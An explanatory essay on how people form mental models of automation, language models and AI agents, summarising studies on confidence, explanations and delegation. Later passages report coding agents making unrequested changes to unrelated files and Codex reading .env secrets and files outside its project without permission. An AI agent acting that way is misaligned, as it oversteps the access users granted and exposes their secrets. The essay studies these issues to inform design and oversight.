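A simulation can resemble a job without making the same demands. For example, people who run a simulated town for an afternoon have no predecessor's notes, deputy or voters. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, used simulations to list 24 kinds of error. This is a good use of simulations because investigators can use the list to decide what to look for at work, even though it doesn't show how often each error happens there.

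Students can sometimes stand in for professionals. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can help to identify safety problems caused by workload. They seem less likely to be good substitutes in studies of mental models, which depend more on what people already know. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared professional and student operators on the same simplified nuclear simulator, which is a sensible way to find out how much the choice of participants matters.

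The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to decide which questions and behaviours to evaluate, start with simple models, and add realism where important gaps remain. It warns that small-scale tests can miss interactions that occur only in the complete system.

By this reasoning, a desktop program is enough to test whether people can learn a rule with two clauses. Testing whether pilots notice a mode change while they are talking to a controller requires the radio calls and the real display, but probably not a realistic view from the window. Researchers who want to know how ten years of service affect a pilot's memory of a rule need pilots who have served that long, however realistic the equipment is.

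Greater realism also reduces the number of situations that testers can afford to try. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 40 sessions in a full simulator would cover about 4 percent of them. Testers could search for troublesome combinations on a cheap simulator and try only the worst in the full one.

Most experiments on mental models pair one person with one machine, so they cannot show whether a colleague would have corrected that person's mistake or shared it. In a survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, military experts and researchers wanted test teams of 6 to 12 members whose tasks depended on one another.

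### What should transfer

Several laboratory findings should hold in the same direction in working systems. People will probably find short, consistent error patterns easier to learn than long or noisy ones, learn more when they see the right answers, and do worse when an update changes where the errors occur. These effects depend on how much evidence a person needs to tell one possible rule from another, and experts need evidence too. But experts may already know the rule from their training, in which case the effects could be small or absent.

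The size of an effect should transfer to a workplace only if the experiment has similar users, costs and mix of cases. The 28 seconds that the risk score saved the fraud analysts is a reasonable first estimate for their team. The scores that people achieved with Marvin depend on a 16-cent penalty and an AI that was wrong one time in five, so they can't be used to estimate how anyone else would perform.

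Some laboratory results should not be applied to working systems at all. The number of trials volunteers need to learn an error pattern does not predict how many years a pilot needs, and the share of volunteers who learn it does not predict the share of operators who have. Designers also should not choose explanations for a working system by asking people which ones they liked in a prediction task.

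A finding about one kind of automation may not hold for another. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making automation's activity more visible helped people when the automation controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear in a further experiment, in which the automation took over carrying out procedures. They advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts more like an agent.

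## Whether users can model language models and AI agents

Skraaning and Jamieson's caution about automation that acts like an agent matters more now than in 2019. A large language model generates text in reply to almost any request. An AI agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Some agents can work for hours or days at a time, according to Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*.

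Language models and AI agents fit poorly with all three views of mental models. Nobody can count a language model's rules as Javaux counted an autopilot's, or merge its states into a small user model. Users could not read the rules from its weights even if the weights were published. But they can ask a language model in ordinary words what it is doing and why, which no pilot can do with an autopilot.

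### Why experience can mislead

In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) pointed out that even developers cannot fully anticipate what a language model can do until someone tries it. The same request can produce different answers because the software often picks each word partly at random. Developers also change their models, often without saying how.

Randomness makes a few trials less informative than they seem. Suppose a model handles a certain request correctly 80 percent of the time. The chance that a user's first three attempts all succeed is

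0.8³ ≈ 0.51

so about half of users would see nothing to suggest that one attempt in five fails.

Small error rates compound when an agent works on a long task. If each step has a 99 percent chance of going right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a task of 10 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and a task of 100 steps only 37 percent. A user who had watched only short tasks would expect too much of long ones. Agents fix some of their own mistakes, so the real success rates should be higher, but to predict them the user has to know which mistakes agents fix.

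A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to files and tools. What a user learns about a model in one product may therefore be wrong in another, or wrong later in the same product. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes the line between what these systems can and cannot do as invisible, uneven and moving. Updates to any AI can also make what users have learned about its errors out of date.

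### What people infer from one answer

Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard physics problem can reasonably infer that she can do simple arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested whether such inferences hold for language models.

In one study, online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, and the study collected 18,972 of these judgements.

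For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time, which suggests that people generalise in fairly regular ways.

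The language models' abilities did not always follow the same pattern. Llama-2 70B, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It tracked the players' positions in one question about a football match but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

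Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. If people give an answer a chance *b* of being correct, it scores

*b* if it is correct, and *a* × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

where *a* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a correct one. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the score between 0 and 1. An *a* of 1 suits someone who would use any answer more likely right than wrong, and an *a* of 99 suits someone who has to be 99 percent sure. These are the scores for four of the models:

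| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

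The results support a weaker claim. When *a* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave its wrong answers roughly a 62 percent chance of being correct, compared with 61 percent for Alpaca's. The difference is tiny and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

The score also doesn't account for how often each model is wrong. People were slightly worse at doubting GPT-4's mistakes, but GPT-4 made fewer of them. Suppose a weak model gets 60 out of 100 questions wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong, and people use an answer as often as they expect it to be correct. They would use about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one.

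Vafa and colleagues are right that a more capable model can mislead its users more. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only correct answers. A user who assumes the second model can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, gets a third of the answers wrong.

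The models in the study are now outdated. Current models get far fewer of these questions wrong, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey with them. Higher accuracy makes it safer to assume an answer is correct, but it also gives users fewer mistakes to learn from.

A later test suggests that expertise may not help much. In a pilot for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning read descriptions of AI tests and predicted the accuracy scores. Their 140 predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average score. The pilot was very small, and predicting a score from a description differs from predicting whether a familiar model will handle the next request.

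### Confidence that users cannot see

When a language model chooses among four answers, it gives each one a probability. The probability of the chosen answer is a measure of the model's confidence, and it provides information about the model's reliability that users do not normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared this measure with what people inferred from the model's written explanations.

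The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. With the models' ordinary explanations, the results were:

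| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This was partly because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the two models were right only about half the time, which is less than someone used to better performance would expect. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

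The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, and the model would have been right 39 percent of the time.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence sensibly in response to these phrases. They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

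Steyvers and colleagues then used existing data to work out what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the estimates that people had made when the two happened to match. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than those in the first experiment, and were closer to the models' true accuracy. The remedy is attractive because users don't need to learn anything about how the model works.

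Users can rely on a model's confidence to predict its performance only if that confidence is reasonably accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three developers to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. All of them were overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

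### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well people predict a model's answers, which is different from judging whether those answers are correct. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot", which was GPT-4. They were then asked to predict the robot's answer to an altered version of the question, rather than give their own. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the altered one might be about a sports car.

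Twenty-eight people made these predictions with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. With the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about seven more correct predictions over the 350 altered questions. Hong and Roth emphasise the improvement in accuracy, but the much larger rise in confidence is worrying for someone supervising an AI.

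The explanations may have contained more useful information than people got from them. When Hong and Roth had other language models make the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. However, the models could apparently decline to guess, which lowered their accuracy, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often.

### What users of agents believe

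Research on agents has mostly recorded users' beliefs without checking them against what the agents do. The blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises Michelle Brachman and colleagues' study of 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to look for information. Seventeen described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned ideas such as language models.

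Thinking of the chatbot as a search engine is a reasonable start, since it did search, but this view becomes misleading if the user also assumes that each sentence comes straight from a source. Many participants judged answers by simple signs such as length, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers.

Sixteen of the 24 people wanted to know more about how the system worked, but only 11 of them opened the details it offered. One reason may be that reading the details takes effort. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to indicate whether a chatbot's statements are accurate, wanted to see exactly which information supported a claim but worried that checking sources would take a lot of work.

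Petridis and colleagues studied people with much more experience of agents. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution to imagine delegating a project lasting several months. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 writing them for an AI. The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague 175. The differences in content reflected four beliefs:

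| Belief about the AI | What participants added |
|---|---|
| It follows the letter of an instruction but misses the purpose | Step-by-step tasks and detailed descriptions of the result |
| It carries on when it should stop and ask | Compulsory check-ins, some of them daily |
| It knows a great deal but may apply it wrongly | Lists of approved sources |
| Its time and attention are almost unlimited | Masses of background material |

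One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain, whereas a human colleague would realise that the project needed something simpler. Another expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead".

Participants also shortened the human version to save their colleague's time, so the extra length does not measure distrust alone. The study also does not show whether the beliefs were accurate, because no AI carried out the instructions. Petridis and colleagues call their results a snapshot and expect some of these beliefs to become outdated as AI improves.

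Tests of coding agents give some idea of which beliefs were right. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that agents often did more than the task required. They made unintended changes to code in up to 59 percent of cases and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent. On some tasks, they created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79 percent of runs. This fits the belief that an AI will carry on when it should stop, but fits less well with the belief that it follows its instructions literally, since nobody had told the agents to do these things.

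The agents still appeared to complete their tasks, so a user who checked only the final result would not have noticed the extra changes. People can also misunderstand an agent while watching it work. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people designed and tested agents that operate a computer. They had trouble finding the causes of unwanted behaviour because they misread how the agents made decisions, and most relied mainly on the reasoning the agents displayed.

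### The files that Git ignores

In Sanchez and colleagues' example, a programmer wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. Such a mistake can be reasonable. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a file called .env and list it in .gitignore so that Git, the version-control software, does not include it when they share their code. The belief that listed files stay private works well enough for Git, but it becomes dangerous when the programmer starts using an agent, which can open files without going through Git.

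Sanchez and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how many programmers hold the belief. But the behaviour is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints from users of coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. One user reported that Codex did not respect .gitignore and had no way to hide sensitive files. Another said it had read a .env file without permission while trying to fix a test. These are individual reports, and later versions of Codex may behave differently.

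Reading the documentation might not have helped. Another user complained that Codex read files outside the project folder, although its documentation said it could not. Javaux likewise found that the airline manual misstated some of the autopilot's rules.

The programmer's mistake is mostly about the software around the neural network. That software sets the permissions that determine which files an agent can open, and it can follow fixed rules. Designers could therefore give users a small, exact model of what an agent can read, change and send, even though no such model exists for what it will do. For example, an on-screen list of the files the agent can read would correct the programmer's belief.

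A programmer could understand perfectly how a language model predicts the next word and still be wrong about .gitignore, just as writers who learned how an assistant produced its suggestions were no better at catching its mistakes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that these models predict the next piece of text, but argues that this is misleading as a complete account of the systems built on them.

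People can also trust a system more because their mental model of it leaves things out. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people had simpler mental models of chatbot services involving third parties than of first-party ones. They also trusted the third-party services more and had fewer concerns about them. Wang and colleagues attribute both differences to the simpler mental models.

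### Whether conversation can replace prediction

Users might not need to predict an agent so well if it could explain its plans and accept corrections. A manager can work with a new employee without knowing exactly what the employee will do, because either can ask questions. Participants in Petridis and colleagues' study wanted an AI that would ask about unclear instructions before starting work.

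Some evidence suggests that a system can take over part of the work of understanding from its users. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) tested a dialogue system that adapted to its users' expectations, and found that more of its conversations succeeded than those of versions that did not adapt. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models track what each user understands so that they can teach the user how the models work. This would require the models to describe themselves accurately.

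In studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, participants who had more explanation to read became more confident but little or no more accurate. Better writing would probably widen this gap between confidence and accuracy unless the explanations also became more informative.

Correcting an agent's mistakes works only if the user notices them while they can still be fixed. If an agent writes a report in the wrong tone, the user can notice and ask for another draft. If it changes an unrelated file, the user may not find out for weeks, but can restore an old copy if there is one. If it sends a password to an outside company, the user cannot take it back, so the user needs an accurate belief about what the agent will do before it acts.

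Petridis and colleagues suggest "test runs", in which an agent first completes a miniature version of the project so that users can see some of its behaviour instead of imagining it. Nobody has tested the idea on long projects, but our programmer could try it in a minute by putting a fake password in a file listed in .gitignore and asking the agent to find it. If the agent returns the password, the programmer knows that it can read ignored files. If it doesn't, the programmer has learned much less, because the agent may be able to read the file but not have looked there.
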